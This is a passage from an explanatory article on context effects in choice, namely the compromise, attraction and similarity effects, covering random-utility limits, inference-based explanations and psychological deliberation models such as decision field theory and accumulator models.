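| Grills of 220, 280 and 340 sq. in. | 27% | 44% | 29% | 28% |
| Grills of 280, 340 and 400 sq. in. | 26% | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| Calculators with 8, 16 and 24 functions | 5% | 48% | 47% | 15% |
| Calculators with 16, 24 and 32 functions | 26% | 45% | 29% | 27% |
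| Calculators with 24, 32 and 40 functions | 36% | 40% | 24% | 29% |

The middle option was chosen most often in all six sets. For each product, it got about 44% of choices across the three sets, more than three standard errors above one third.

This counts against reweighting only if the scores rise in a straight line with square inches, pounds and functions. If each extra square inch is worth less than the last, the middle grill lies slightly above the line between the other two. If its scores are (3.1, 3.1) and the others' are (4, 2) and (2, 4), weights of about 2.3 on both attributes give it 44% of choices. With constant weights, curved scores would not explain why a grill's relative share depended on its position. Letting the weights vary without restriction would explain it, but only because the model could then fit any shares.

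Even when the options lie on a straight line, reweighting can raise the middle option's relative share if that option did badly in pairwise choices. For example, it might get 45% against each end option and then a third of choices when all three are available, which is a relative share of 50%, though it still wouldn't come first.

Differences between people can't give m the largest share in the population either. For each person, P(m) is a weighted geometric mean of P(x) and P(z), which is never larger than the ordinary weighted average λP(x) + (1 − λ)P(z). Averaging over people preserves this inequality, even if each person's weights also depend on the choice set. Chang and colleagues proved a related result for many other distributions of the random part of utility. It no longer applies if each product has its own constant, for example for the appeal of its brand.

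### Weak and strong effects

Random utility models don't have to be built from attribute weights, so they can allow a middle option to come first. Davis-Stober and colleagues worked out which context effects these models allow. The distinction between weak effects, which change an option's relative share, and strong effects, which change its total share, applies to similarity and decoys as well as to compromise. Every strong effect also counts as a weak one. Some experiments compare two sets of three options that have two options in common, rather than comparing a set of three with a pair. In those experiments, an effect means that one shared option has a larger total share in the first set and the other has a larger total share in the second.

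| Effect | IIA | Simple scalability | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, from a pair to a set of three | Fails | Can hold | Can hold |
| Strong, from a pair to a set of three | Fails | Can hold | Fails |
| Between two sets of three | Fails | Fails | Can hold |

Authors use different names for these conditions. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006) describes IIA and regularity as logically unconnected, but its "IIA" is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, which concerns choices between pairs. The constant ratio rule does imply regularity.

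A weak compromise effect can occur even if everyone has a fixed ranking. In an example from Davis-Stober and colleagues, adapted here to grills, four groups of equal size rank a small, a medium and a large grill as follows:

- small, large, medium
- medium, small, large
- medium, large, small
- large, small, medium

When any two of the three grills are on offer, each gets half of the choices. When all three are on offer, the medium one gets half and the others get a quarter each. The medium grill's share of the choices between it and either of the others rises from 50% to 67%, but its total share stays at 50%, so regularity holds. The similarity effect is also compatible with random utility, as in the example of the two buses.

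Huber and colleagues' 1982 definition makes asymmetric dominance a strong effect. Hardly anyone chooses the decoy, so a weak version of the effect is usually a strong one too.

When an experiment compares two sets of three options, regularity limits how much the target's share can differ between them. Let p be the target's share in the pair. Adding the target's own decoy to the pair cannot raise the target's share above p. Adding the competitor's decoy cannot raise the competitor's share above 1 − p, so the target must get at least p minus that decoy's share. The target's share can therefore be higher with its own decoy by no more than the share of the competitor's decoy. If 10% of people choose the competitor's decoy, fixed rankings can explain a change from 40% to 50%, but if only 2% choose it, they can explain a change of at most 2 points.

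### Pooling people with different tastes

Most of these experiments compare groups of people, and a group can break IIA even if nobody in it does, as with the commuters who valued cars and buses differently. For compromise problems, the direction in which the relative share then moves matters. Suppose half of all buyers have weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and the other half have weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Given x = (4, 2) and y = (2, 4), buyers of the first type choose x over y at odds of 7.4 to 1, and buyers of the second type choose y over x at the same odds, so x and y each get 50% overall.

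A new option, (5, 1), is then added. Buyers of the first type like it even better than x and choose it 71% of the time, while buyers of the second type choose it only 4% of the time. Within each type, the odds between x and y stay the same. Overall, x gets 19% of choices, y gets 44% and the new option gets 37%. Among choices of x or y, the share of x falls from 50% to 30%, because most of the people still choosing between them are now of the second type.

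Economists call this model random coefficients logit. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2023), in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, describe it as the main model used in empirical research. They distinguish it from mixed logit, which does not require people's utilities to be weighted sums of attributes and can approximate any random utility model.

Simonson and Tversky acknowledged in a footnote that differences in taste can change relative shares in this way. They also noted that regularity still holds when individuals' choices are pooled. If adding an option never raises any individual's probability of choosing x, it can't raise the average probability either.

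In the example, the new option made x a compromise between (5, 1) and (2, 4), but pooling lowered x's share relative to y. The same happens in logit with any mix of constant weights when the options lie on a straight line. The people most likely to switch to the new option are also those most likely to prefer x to y, so the remaining buyers lean more toward y. Pooling can therefore explain why IIA fails, but it can't explain a compromise effect for options on a straight line.

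### The ranking condition

Tversky and Simonson used a more general form of this argument, without attribute weights or straight lines, to show that the compromise effect counts against value maximization. Value maximization is the theory that each person has a fixed value for every option and picks the available option they value most. Let y lie between x and z on every attribute. The ranking condition is that people who like z best are at least as likely as everyone else to prefer y to x. For example, people who like the most expensive camera best should be at least as likely as others to prefer the mid-range camera to the cheapest one.

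The next step uses only averages. When x and y are the only options, the share of y is the proportion of all people who prefer y to x. When z is added, the people who like z best choose it, and the relative share of y is the proportion who prefer y to x among those who remain. Under the ranking condition, the people who left were at least as favorable to y, so this proportion can't be higher than before:

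share of y in the pair {x, y} ≥ P(y) / [P(y) + P(x)] when all three are on offer

Under the betweenness inequality, adding an option at one end never raises the middle option's share relative to the other end. A compromise effect violates the inequality, and polarization violates it in one direction.

The camera experiment shows how much the ranking condition adds to fixed rankings. Fixed rankings alone require only that the middle Minolta's share be at least as large against the cheapest camera as among all three. Its share was 50% in the pair and 57% among all three, and that 7-point shortfall could easily be due to chance. Under the ranking condition, the people who chose the most expensive camera must also prefer the middle one to the cheapest at least as often as the others did, which was 72% of the time. The middle camera should then get at least 72% in the pair, 22 points more than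 it did.

Value maximization can explain these choices only if almost everyone who chose the $470 camera preferred the $170 camera to the $240 one. A few buyers might have that preference. For example, someone who wants a feature that only the $470 camera has might decide to save money if that camera isn't available. But it is hard to believe that nearly all of them have it.

Simonson and Tversky called the conditions behind the inequality very plausible and said data had confirmed them. Davis-Stober and colleagues consider the ranking condition compelling but note that its plausibility is a matter of judgment. The case for the condition is strongest when the middle option is at least as good as a weighted average of the other two on every attribute. Then nobody who wants more of each attribute and prefers balanced combinations to extreme ones can rank the middle option last. In the grill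 example with four groups, half the people rank the medium grill last, and without them there would be no compromise effect.

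## Whether context effects are errors: explanations from inference and noise, since 1995

Tversky and Simonson argued in 1993 that the experimental data were inconsistent with value maximization. If adding a decoy raises another option's share, either some people aren't choosing the option they value most or an option's value to them depends on the choice set, but the shares don't show which.

The assumption that values are fixed is easier to give up. People who aren't sure what an option is worth have to estimate it, and the other options on offer may give them good reason to revise their estimate. They could then violate regularity even if they always chose the option with the highest estimated value. In 1992, Simonson and Tversky accepted that context can be informative in this way. But they also found context effects where they thought the context was uninformative, and concluded that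 people draw inferences from context whether or not they have good reason to.

### Learning from what shops sell

In *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, Wernerfelt (1995) started from the idea that people may know how their tastes compare with others' without knowing which product suits them. Someone buying a first tent may not understand the waterproof ratings but may know that their needs are about average. If shops stock what campers want, the buyer can use the tents on the shelf to work out which rating an average camper needs.

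Suppose that tents have ratings from 1 to 4, and that new campers think the typical camper is equally likely to need a 2 or a 3. Either way, half of all campers have typical needs, a quarter need a tent rated one step lower, and a quarter need one rated a step higher. Campers know which group they belong to. A tent with the right rating is worth 10 points, and each step above or below that rating lowers its value by 4 points, since a tent rated too low can leak and one rated too high can be needlessly heavy. Shops stock only the three ratings that campers need, and a shop with room for two leaves out one of the three at random.

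A camper can't infer the typical need from a shop that has only a 2 and a 3. For a camper with typical needs, each tent has an even chance of being right, so each is worth 8 points on average. If the shop also has a 4, the typical need must be 3, because otherwise nobody would need a 4. The camper should now choose the 3, which is worth 10 points, over the 2 and the 4, which are worth 6 each.

| Tents on offer | Best choice for a camper with typical needs | Shares among all campers |
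|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Either | 50%, 50% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 25%, 50%, 25% |

Adding the 4 raises the 3's share relative to the 2 from 50% to 67%. This is a compromise effect, and it violates the betweenness inequality even though every camper makes the best choice they can. If 60% of campers had typical needs, the 3's total share would rise from 50% to 60%, which would also violate regularity.

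Buyers who are uncertain about their own tastes may also choose middle options out of caution, to avoid being badly wrong about either attribute. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) argues that some statistical models of the compromise effect follow from rational choice under risk when preferences are uncertain. But caution alone would make a grill with moderate attributes attractive in every set, so it can't explain why the same grill does better in the middle of a set than at one end. For that to happen, the set must also change what buyers believe or how they compare the grills.

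The tent example takes the shops' behavior as given. In *Contextual Inference in Markets*, Kamenica (2008) showed that compromise effects can also arise when companies choose their product ranges knowing that buyers will learn from them. Kamenica, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Why We Like Middle Options, Small Menus*, describes "premium loss leaders", expensive products of excessively high quality that lose money but increase demand for others. The $429 bread machine at Williams-Sonoma may have increased demand for the $275 one in this way, whether or not the company intended it.

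Kamenica used the same reasoning to explain choice overload, in which people buy less when a shop offers more products. Suppose three varieties of jam suit 50%, 30% and 20% of buyers, and shops stock the most popular ones first. A buyer who knows nothing about jam and picks at random has a 50% chance of a suitable jar when only one variety is on sale, 40% with two and 33% with all three.

### How much inference explains

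In an experiment, a researcher chooses the options, so they need not reflect what anyone wants. But participants usually don't know how they were chosen, and may treat them as they would a shop's range. Wernerfelt argued that a rule that works well in shops could therefore produce compromise effects in experiments.

Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tried to measure how much of the context effect comes from inference. They ran a standard context experiment and asked people where they thought the available products lay on a line from low price and quality to high price and quality. From the answers, they calculated how large the effect would be if it came from inference alone. Inference accounted for two thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories. The estimate may be too high, because a product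 can seem better or more expensive by contrast with the other options, without any reasoning about other buyers.

A price list for *The Economist* shows how hard it can be to separate inference from other causes. It offered a web subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and print and web together for $125. In *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects*, Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004) showed the list to 29 business students, and 21 chose the combined subscription, compared with 13 of 30 students who saw the list without the print subscription. The print subscription is a decoy, since it costs as much as the combined one and includes less. But readers also learn from it that the publisher charges $125 for print alone, which may suggest that the combined offer is a bargain, although they learn nothing about how often they would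 read a printed magazine.

People can also learn from the options on offer how much an attribute should count. In *Discriminating Consumer*, Bertini and Wathieu reported three controlled experiments and one natural experiment in which people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when many similar products were available. They argue that people infer from a crowded range that other buyers care about small differences in quality, and so give quality more weight themselves.

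### What a comparison reveals

Someone who knows their own tastes perfectly may still miscalculate what an option is worth. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argued in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that such a person should pay attention to decoys.

Their simplest argument uses three options, A, B and D. A person knows nothing about their values except that the same random process produced all three. The six possible rankings are then equally likely, so B is better than A with probability 1/2. The person then learns that B is better than D. Three rankings remain: B > A > D, B > D > A, and A > B > D. B is ahead of A in two of them, so the probability that B is better than A has risen to 2/3. The person should therefore choose B, even though nobody has compared it with A.

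The argument depends on how D came to be on offer. If someone makes D by removing a feature from B, B will be better than D whatever B is worth, and the comparison gives no information about A. Experimenters make decoys in much the same way. Howes and colleagues linked their result to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and the contestant may switch to another. The right answer to that problem also depends on how the host picks the door.

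The full model concerns gambles, each with a probability p of winning a payoff v. It has five steps:

1. From experience, the person knows how probabilities and payoffs vary among gambles in general.
2. The person estimates the value of each gamble on offer, with a random error. In the simplest version, the estimate is p × v plus the error.
3. For each pair of gambles, the person notes which has the higher probability and which has the higher payoff, or that the two are about equal. Some of these comparisons may be wrong, but their errors are partly independent of those in step 2.
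4. The person works out what each gamble is worth on average, given the estimates and comparisons.
5. The person chooses the gamble with the highest average.

The comparisons in step 3 can favor one gamble even without the estimates. Suppose that probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, payoffs are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the two are unrelated. With three gambles, the highest probability is 0.75 on average, the middle one 0.5 and the lowest 0.25, and the average payoffs are $75, $50 and $25. Multiplying them gives the average value of a gamble from its ranks alone:

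| Gamble | Rank on probability | Rank on payoff | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of a decoy | Highest | Middle | $37.50 |
| Competitor | Lowest | Highest | $18.75 |
| Decoy | Middle | Lowest | $12.50 |
| Middle option in a compromise set | Middle | Middle | $25.00 |
| Option at either end | Highest on one | Lowest on the other | $18.75 |

With only two gambles, each better on one attribute, both are worth about $22. Adding a decoy gives the target a clear lead, and adding a third gamble at one end gives the one now in the middle a smaller lead. Howes and colleagues used different distributions, under which the competitor was slightly better with only the two gambles and the target was best once the decoy was added.

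The compromise result depends on multiplying the two attributes to get an option's value. If value were instead a weighted sum of the attributes, each spread evenly, ranks alone would still favor a decoy's target, but the middle option could not have a higher average value than both extreme options. This explanation of compromise therefore works better for gambles than for cameras or grills.

### What the simulations showed

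Howes and colleagues carried out step 4 by simulating between one and fifty billion choice sets and averaging the true values in those that produced the same estimates and comparisons. When the estimates contained errors, simulated choosers who used both estimates and comparisons won more than those who used estimates alone. The attraction effect appeared only when the estimates contained errors. It grew stronger as those errors got larger and weaker as mistakes in the comparisons became more frequent.

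They then applied the model to gambles from an experiment by Douglas Wedell. In one problem, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both respects, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both. Each person saw both versions, and in about 20% of cases they switched gambles, choosing the target (the one the decoy favored) both times. This switch was more common than the opposite one for three decoy positions, but not for a control position that favored neither gamble.

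Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters to fit the model to these rates, with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. The fitted model also reproduced the absence of an effect in the control position. When they fitted the model only to the rate of opposite switches, it still predicted an attraction effect in the correct three positions, but the effect was larger than the one people showed.

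The model also produces a similarity effect, mainly because two nearly identical gambles split the choices that one of them would get alone. Jonathan Pettibone found that attraction and compromise effects were weaker when people had 2 seconds to look at the options than when they had 8. The model reproduces this only with the added assumption that hurrying makes the comparisons less reliable. If hurrying mainly increased the errors in the estimates, the model would predict stronger effects.

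### Options people had already seen

In the 1992 microwave and camera experiments, context effects appeared even when students with the shorter list had already seen the third product, which is hard to explain by inference. Supporters of the inference account can reply that inference explains only part of the effect, as the estimate by Zettelmeyer and colleagues suggests. They could also say that students took the shorter list as a hint about which products deserved attention, but this is difficult to test because almost any list could be taken as such a hint.

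These experiments may also count against the noise account, depending on whether people compare the available products with one they have seen but can't choose. If they don't, the effect should survive. But Howes and colleagues assumed elsewhere that people do make such comparisons. On that assumption, students who remembered the third oven could have used it even when it was not on their list, so the model can explain the result only if many of them forgot or ignored it.

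Direct tests with unavailable options have given mixed results. The model predicts that an unavailable option reduces the share of a similar but worse option. Alireza Soltani and colleagues found this when they showed people three gambles for 8 seconds, removed one and gave them 2 seconds to choose. But with consumer products, Pettibone and Wedell found significant increases in the worse option's share in four of five conditions in one experiment and two of five in another. In the second experiment, 79 of 262 people showed a consistent increase, 27 showed a consistent decrease, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

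Timing may explain some of the disagreement. In a study by Daniele Scarpi and Gabriele Pizzi, the similar option gained when people knew in advance that the better one was unavailable and lost when they found out only after trying to choose it. Howes and colleagues acknowledged that their model cannot easily predict this difference.

### Gambles with stated payoffs

Gambles test the two accounts differently because, when people know a gamble's payoffs and probabilities, a third gamble tells them nothing more about it. Simonson and Tversky therefore thought that people could learn nothing from context in the study by Payne, Bettman and Simonson, in which they played one of their chosen bets for money. People who are unsure how cautious they are compared with others might still look to the available bets for guidance, but they would have to believe that the bets reflected what other people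 wanted.

The noise account can more easily explain decoy effects when payoffs are stated, because people still have to combine the numbers, and the bets in that study had three possible outcomes each. It also implies that decoys should matter less when one gamble is clearly better than the other, and Howes and colleagues say an earlier experiment found this. A stricter test would be to print the average value next to each gamble. In the model, someone who cares only about average value and trusts the printed figure should then ignore the decoy.

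In Wedell's experiment, using the decoy to choose between the target and the competitor gained people almost nothing, because both always had average values of about $10. Using the decoy helps only when the gambles differ in value. Howes and colleagues found that the predicted effect persists even when high payoffs usually come with low probabilities, and disappears only when the correlation between payoff and probability is stronger than about −0.9. But someone who noticed that the targets and competitors were all worth about the same would have no reason to keep using the decoy.

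Another test is to ask people how much they would pay. If a decoy teaches them that the target is worth more, they should offer more for it. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports that context affects these prices less than it affects choices, and proposes that naming a price makes people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost. This is compatible with inference, since people with better information from elsewhere should rely less on the set, but also with the view that many context effects come from comparisons people make only when they have to choose.

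### Rational by what standard

Earlier Bayesian accounts, in which people combine what they see with prior expectations, differ over what people infer from a decoy. According to Howes and colleagues, Pradeep Shenoy and Angela Yu proposed in 2013 that people use the options on offer to estimate a fair rate of exchange between attributes such as price and quality, and that a decoy changes this estimate. Researchers have reported context effects in hummingbirds, honeybees and an amoeba-like organism. These organisms can't be reasoning about what a shop's other customers want, so an explanation that relies on such reasoning can't cover every case.

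Context effects can also be defended without assuming uncertainty about value. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) suggest that both the attraction effect and the compromise effect may come from choosing without a single criterion for ranking the options, which they treat as a kind of bargaining. For example, two advisers, one who cares only about price and one who cares only about quality, could settle on the option whose worse ranking is as good as possible. With two options, each adviser's favorite comes last for the other, so the options tie. Adding a decoy leaves the target first for one adviser and second for the other, while the competitor drops to third for one of them, so the target wins. In a compromise set, the middle option wins because it is second for both advisers, while each end option is third for one. The rule is consistent and treats both attributes equally,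 but it still violates value maximization because an option's rank depends on what else is on offer.

Howes and colleagues concluded that context effects are evidence that people maximize value within the limits of their minds. Their results support the weaker conclusion that maximizing value with imperfect information can produce these effects. They accept that simpler methods would also produce the effects if they compared options, and could still lead to better decisions than noisy estimates alone. They suggest that existing models of deliberation, in which preferences build up through repeated comparisons, may describe such methods.

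## Models of the deliberation behind context effects, since 2001

Since 2001, psychologists have modeled the deliberation behind context effects. Their models describe what happens between seeing the options and choosing one, so they predict how long a decision takes as well as what people choose.

Researchers wanted one model for the attraction, compromise and similarity effects because elimination by aspects can't explain the attraction effect and the 1993 model can't explain the similarity effect. A full theory also has to explain where the similarity effect ends and the attraction effect begins, which a separate theory for each effect wouldn't do. A new option close to x takes share from x if it is about as good, but adds to x's share if it is clearly worse. Joel Huber and Christopher Puto found both results in a single 1983 study by gradually improving an inferior option until it became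 a serious rival.

### Decision field theory, step by step

Roe and colleagues proposed such a theory, multialternative decision field theory, and illustrated it with cars. Car A scores 1 on economy and 3 on quality, and car B scores 3 on economy and 1 on quality. The decision has four steps, and the first three repeat many times:

1. Attention falls on one attribute. In the main simulation this is quality 45% of the time, economy 43% of the time and some minor attribute otherwise.
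2. The person compares each car's score on that attribute with the average score of the other cars. The difference is the car's valence.
3. Each car's preference changes. It keeps 94% of its previous level, gains the valence, and loses a small fraction of each rival's preference. This loss is called inhibition, and it is stronger between similar cars.
4. The person chooses the car with the highest preference when time runs out, or the first car whose preference reaches a threshold.

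For a car with one near rival and one distant rival, the third step is

new preference = 0.94 × old preference + valence − 0.025 × near rival's preference − 0.001 × distant rival's preference

The attribute weights fluctuate from moment to moment, but their averages don't depend on the choice set. If attention is steady and there are no minor attributes, carry-over or inhibition, the model ranks options in the same order as the constant-weights model.

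When a decoy, D, is added with scores of 0.5 on economy and 2.5 on quality, the valences while attention is on quality are +1.25 for A, −1.75 for B and +0.5 for D. While attention is on economy, they are −0.75, +2.25 and −1.5. If attention divides evenly between the two attributes, the averages are +0.25 for both A and B and −0.5 for D, so the comparisons alone favor neither A nor B.

Inhibition separates the preferences for A and B. The decoy's preference becomes negative, so subtracting a fraction of it from A's raises A's preference. Car B is too different from the decoy to benefit much. With the numbers above, the average preferences settle at about 9.2 for A, 4.2 for B and −12.2 for D. Without inhibition, A and B would both settle at about 4.2.

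In the simulations of Roe and colleagues, A's share rose from .55 in the pair to .65 when they added a decoy with the same quality as A but worse economy. As they also lowered the decoy's quality, moving it further from A, A's share fell to .63, then .58, then back to .55. Setting inhibition to zero also removed the effect.

In the model, the attraction effect weakens with distance because Roe and colleagues assumed that inhibition does, and they set the strength of inhibition by hand for each decoy. They cited two experimental papers from 1991 in which the attraction effect weakened with distance. But in the 1982 experiments, the extreme range decoy worked as well as the nearer one.

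### From rival to decoy

The similarity effect has a different cause in this model. If a car S is almost the same as A, preference for both rises when attention is on quality and falls when it is on economy. A and S therefore split the choices made when attention favors quality, while B gets those made when it favors economy. The effect doesn't require inhibition and is strongest without it.

Roe and colleagues also simulated the change that Huber and Puto studied. The third car is slightly better than A on quality, and its economy gets worse from row to row. Without the third car, A gets 55% of choices.

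| Third car's economy score | A | B | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 0.65 | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| 0.55 | 61% | 38% | 1% |

In the first row, the third car is a serious rival and hurts A much more than it hurts B. In the last two rows, it acts as a decoy, and A does better than when only A and B are offered. The same inhibition strengths produce both results.

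For the compromise effect, all three cars have an average valence of zero, so none is ahead in the long run. The middle car has strong inhibitory links to both end cars, so preference for it tends to move in the opposite direction to preference for them. Preferences for the two end cars therefore tend to rise and fall together, and these cars split the choices that either would win. In one simulation, the middle car got 48% of choices and the end cars got 27% and 25%, although every pair was evenly matched.

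Roe and colleagues found all three effects over a wide range of inhibition strengths and noise levels. But inhibition must not be too strong. If the share of preference that carries over from one step to the next and the inhibition between two similar options add up to more than 1, the gap in preference between them grows without limit. In the main simulations the sum is 0.965. In a simulation of different decoys it is 0.95 + 0.09 = 1.04, so the gap grows by about 4% at each step. This is harmless if a threshold ends the process, but with a distant deadline the preferences become absurdly large.

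### Loss aversion in a race

The leaky competing accumulator, published by Marius Usher and James McClelland in 2004, also has shifting attention, fading memory and inhibition, but its inhibition is equally strong between all options. Each option has an activation, which corresponds to preference and can't fall below zero, so a decoy can't boost a nearby option by having negative activation. The model instead uses two ideas from Tversky and Simonson, that people compare options in pairs and that disadvantages count for more than advantages.

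If each point of disadvantage counts double, the target (4, 2) and the competitor (2, 4) each score −2 against the other. Against the decoy (3, 2), the target scores +1, while the competitor scores +2 on one attribute and −2 on the other, for a net of 0. The target's total is therefore −1 and the competitor's is −2. The same weighting favors middle options, as in the 1992 explanation of extremeness aversion. The similarity effect again comes from shifting attention.

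In *Preference reversal in multiattribute choice* (2010), Usher, Konstantinos Tsetsos and Nick Chater compared simulations of decision field theory and the leaky competing accumulator, and argued that the accumulator is more robust. Its drawback is that it takes loss aversion as a basic assumption, whereas decision field theory does not.

### Weights that depend on similarity

Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote (2014), in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice*, kept the pairwise comparisons but dropped loss aversion. In their model, the value of x in comparison with y is

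V(x, y) = w₁ × (x₁ − y₁) + w₂ × (x₂ − y₂)

where each weight equals exp(−λ × gap), and the gap is the size of the difference between x and y on that attribute. Small gaps get more weight, on the theory that people look longer at values that are hard to tell apart. Attribute weights therefore depend on the options on offer, but no single weight holds for the whole set. Speed can count heavily between two similar laptops and lightly between two different ones.

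The number λ can differ between advantages and disadvantages. In one demonstration, Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote used 0.2 for advantages and 0.4 for disadvantages, so advantages count for more, the opposite of loss aversion. The table shows the sum of each option's comparisons with its two rivals, using these values for x = (4, 2), y = (2, 4) and three different third options.

| Third option | Total for x | Total for y | Total for the third option |
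|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy (3, 2) | 1.26 | 1.11 | −0.75 |
| Near copy of x (4.1, 1.9) | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Middle option (3, 3) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

The decoy helps x and the near copy hurts it, as they should, but the middle option comes last. If disadvantages had more weight, the middle option would come first, but the near copy would no longer hurt x. The 1993 model had the same conflict between the similarity and compromise effects.

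Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote resolve it by also assuming, citing Chernev, that balanced options can seem better than lopsided ones with the same total score. An extreme option is then worth less overall and acts partly as a decoy for its neighbor. So the model produces all three effects with one set of parameters, but it needs this extra assumption for the compromise effect.

These totals set the average speeds in a race between the options. Evidence for each option grows from a random starting point, at a speed that varies randomly between decisions but stays constant within each one. The first option to reach the threshold is chosen. Because nothing fluctuates during a decision, the model has exact formulas for choices and response times, whereas the two earlier models need heavy computer simulation when people decide in their own time.

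### Counting wins

Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, simplified the comparisons. In their model, a person compares two values on one attribute, and the better value can earn its option one point. A larger lead makes earning the point more likely but doesn't earn extra points. A 10% lead earns the point half the time, and a 20% lead nearly always does. The person stops when one option's score is far enough above the average, typically after two or three comparisons.

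If a decoy is worse than the target on both attributes, as (3, 1) is compared with (4, 2), the target can win three different comparisons and the competitor (2, 4) only two. With the decoy (3, 2), the target and competitor can each win two. The target still gains, because the model assumes that people evaluate a value more often when other options have similar values. The same assumption favors a middle option, which has two near neighbors.

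Of these four models, this is the only one in which options seen earlier matter in the same way as those on offer. Values from earlier choices stay in memory and are included in the comparisons, so one process covers both the background and the local context of the 1993 model. Noguchi and Stewart describe a study that offered shoppers leaving a supermarket a 55% chance of £0.50 or a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between £0.50 and £1.50, the more likely the shopper was to choose the gamble for £1.50. In the model, this happens because £1.50 beats every price in that range, while £0.50 beats none of them.

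### Rectangles and crime suspects

If loss aversion causes context effects, the effects should be weak or absent where people have nothing to lose. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood and three coauthors (2013) had students judge which of three rectangles had the largest area. Height and width replaced price and quality. The target and competitor had equal areas, and each served in both roles over hundreds of trials. The students received no feedback, and their answers had no consequences.

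With a range decoy, students chose the target 51% of the time and the competitor 46%. A frequency decoy made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues had found the same order of effects with beers and cars. In the similarity experiment, students chose the dissimilar rectangle 37% of the time and the similar one 32%. The compromise effect was the weakest. Students chose the middle rectangle 42% of the time and the extreme one 40%, a difference just short of significance in a two-tailed test. In each experiment, roughly two thirds of the students showed the main effect.

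The effects were larger in a crime-suspect task that Trueblood had published in 2012. Students saw two eyewitness scores for each suspect, each rating the strength of the evidence from 0 to 100, and picked the suspect most likely to be guilty. On average they chose the target of a decoy 53% of the time and the competitor 40%. The figures were 51% and 31% for the similarity effect, and 48% and 38% for the compromise effect.

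People don't experience a narrow rectangle as a loss, so loss aversion in the ordinary sense can't be the general cause of context effects, though it could still add to them when people buy things. The formulas could also hold without loss aversion if people give disadvantages extra weight in any comparison, including comparisons of width. Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote considered this change to the leaky competing accumulator but thought it premature, because nobody had shown that the revised model would still explain consumer choices.

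### Second choices, time pressure and eye movements

All of these models can produce the three effects, so telling them apart requires other evidence. In 2008, Usher and two colleagues had people choose from a compromise set, then told them their choice was unavailable and asked them to choose again. In decision field theory, preferences for the two extremes rise and fall together, so people who first picked one extreme should often pick the other next. Most took the middle option, as the leaky competing accumulator predicts.

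Defenders of decision field theory replied that people who pick an extreme option probably care more about one attribute, and that this preference also makes the middle option their natural second choice. The reply is reasonable, since a buyer with constant weights who most wants speed would choose the fastest option and rank the middle one second. This explanation also makes the experiment a weaker test of the models.

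Experiments with time pressure have been no more decisive in distinguishing the models. The attraction and compromise effects grow when people have longer to decide, but decision field theory and both accumulator models predict this. The similarity effect looked like a better test, because decision field theory predicts that it shrinks with time if attention divides evenly between the attributes, while Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote predicted that it would grow. They tested this with two groups of 47 students. One group saw the eyewitness scores for 1, 2 or 5 seconds, and the other saw rectangles for 250, 400 or 800 milliseconds.

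The effect grew with time in both experiments, but decision field theory also predicts this growth if people pay more attention to the attribute on which the dissimilar option is strong. And with only 1 second to look at the scores, students got 40% of the easy control questions right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Many may not have had time to read the numbers, and guessing weakens any effect.

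Eye movements give more direct evidence about the comparisons. Noguchi and Stewart describe experiments in which people looked back and forth between two options on one attribute before moving on. People did this most often between similar options, such as the target and the decoy, or the middle option and either extreme. This fits pairwise comparison better than comparison with the average of the other options. Noguchi and Stewart used these findings to build their own model, so the findings aren't independent evidence for it.

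In the last moments before a choice, people look more and more at the option they are about to pick. According to Noguchi and Stewart, this implies that people stop deliberating when one option is far enough ahead of the others, rather than when it reaches a fixed level. In experiments reviewed in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, steering people's gaze toward an option made them more likely to choose it.

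No model clearly fits the data best. Noguchi and Stewart report that their model accounts for the three effects as well as decision field theory and the linear ballistic accumulator do, and covers a wider range of other findings. A bigger problem for all these models is that most people show each effect when tested on it separately, but very few show all three in the same experiment. A model that produces all three with one set of parameters may therefore describe an average that fits few individuals.

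### Longer looks at similar options

Trueblood, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, proposed a simpler account without inhibition or loss aversion. In their model, a person compares two options on one attribute, and preference for the better option rises while preference for the other falls by the same amount. Longer comparisons produce larger changes. If people spend longer comparing similar values, simulations produce all three effects with only two adjustable numbers, one for the decision threshold and one for how strongly similarity affects comparison time.

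A decoy helps the target because people spend a long time on comparisons that favor the target. In the other two effects, no option has an advantage on average, but preference for the target fluctuates more, so it tends to reach the threshold first. If people instead spend longer comparing dissimilar values, the attraction and compromise effects should reverse.

To test this, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues had people choose among businesses rated by two financial advisers. Before each choice, one group had to find the two most similar ratings from each adviser, and the other group had to find the two least similar. The table shows the target's share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, so 50% means no effect.

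| Effect | After finding similar ratings | After finding dissimilar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 55% | 47% |
| Similarity | 53% | 54% |
| Compromise | 62% | 56% |

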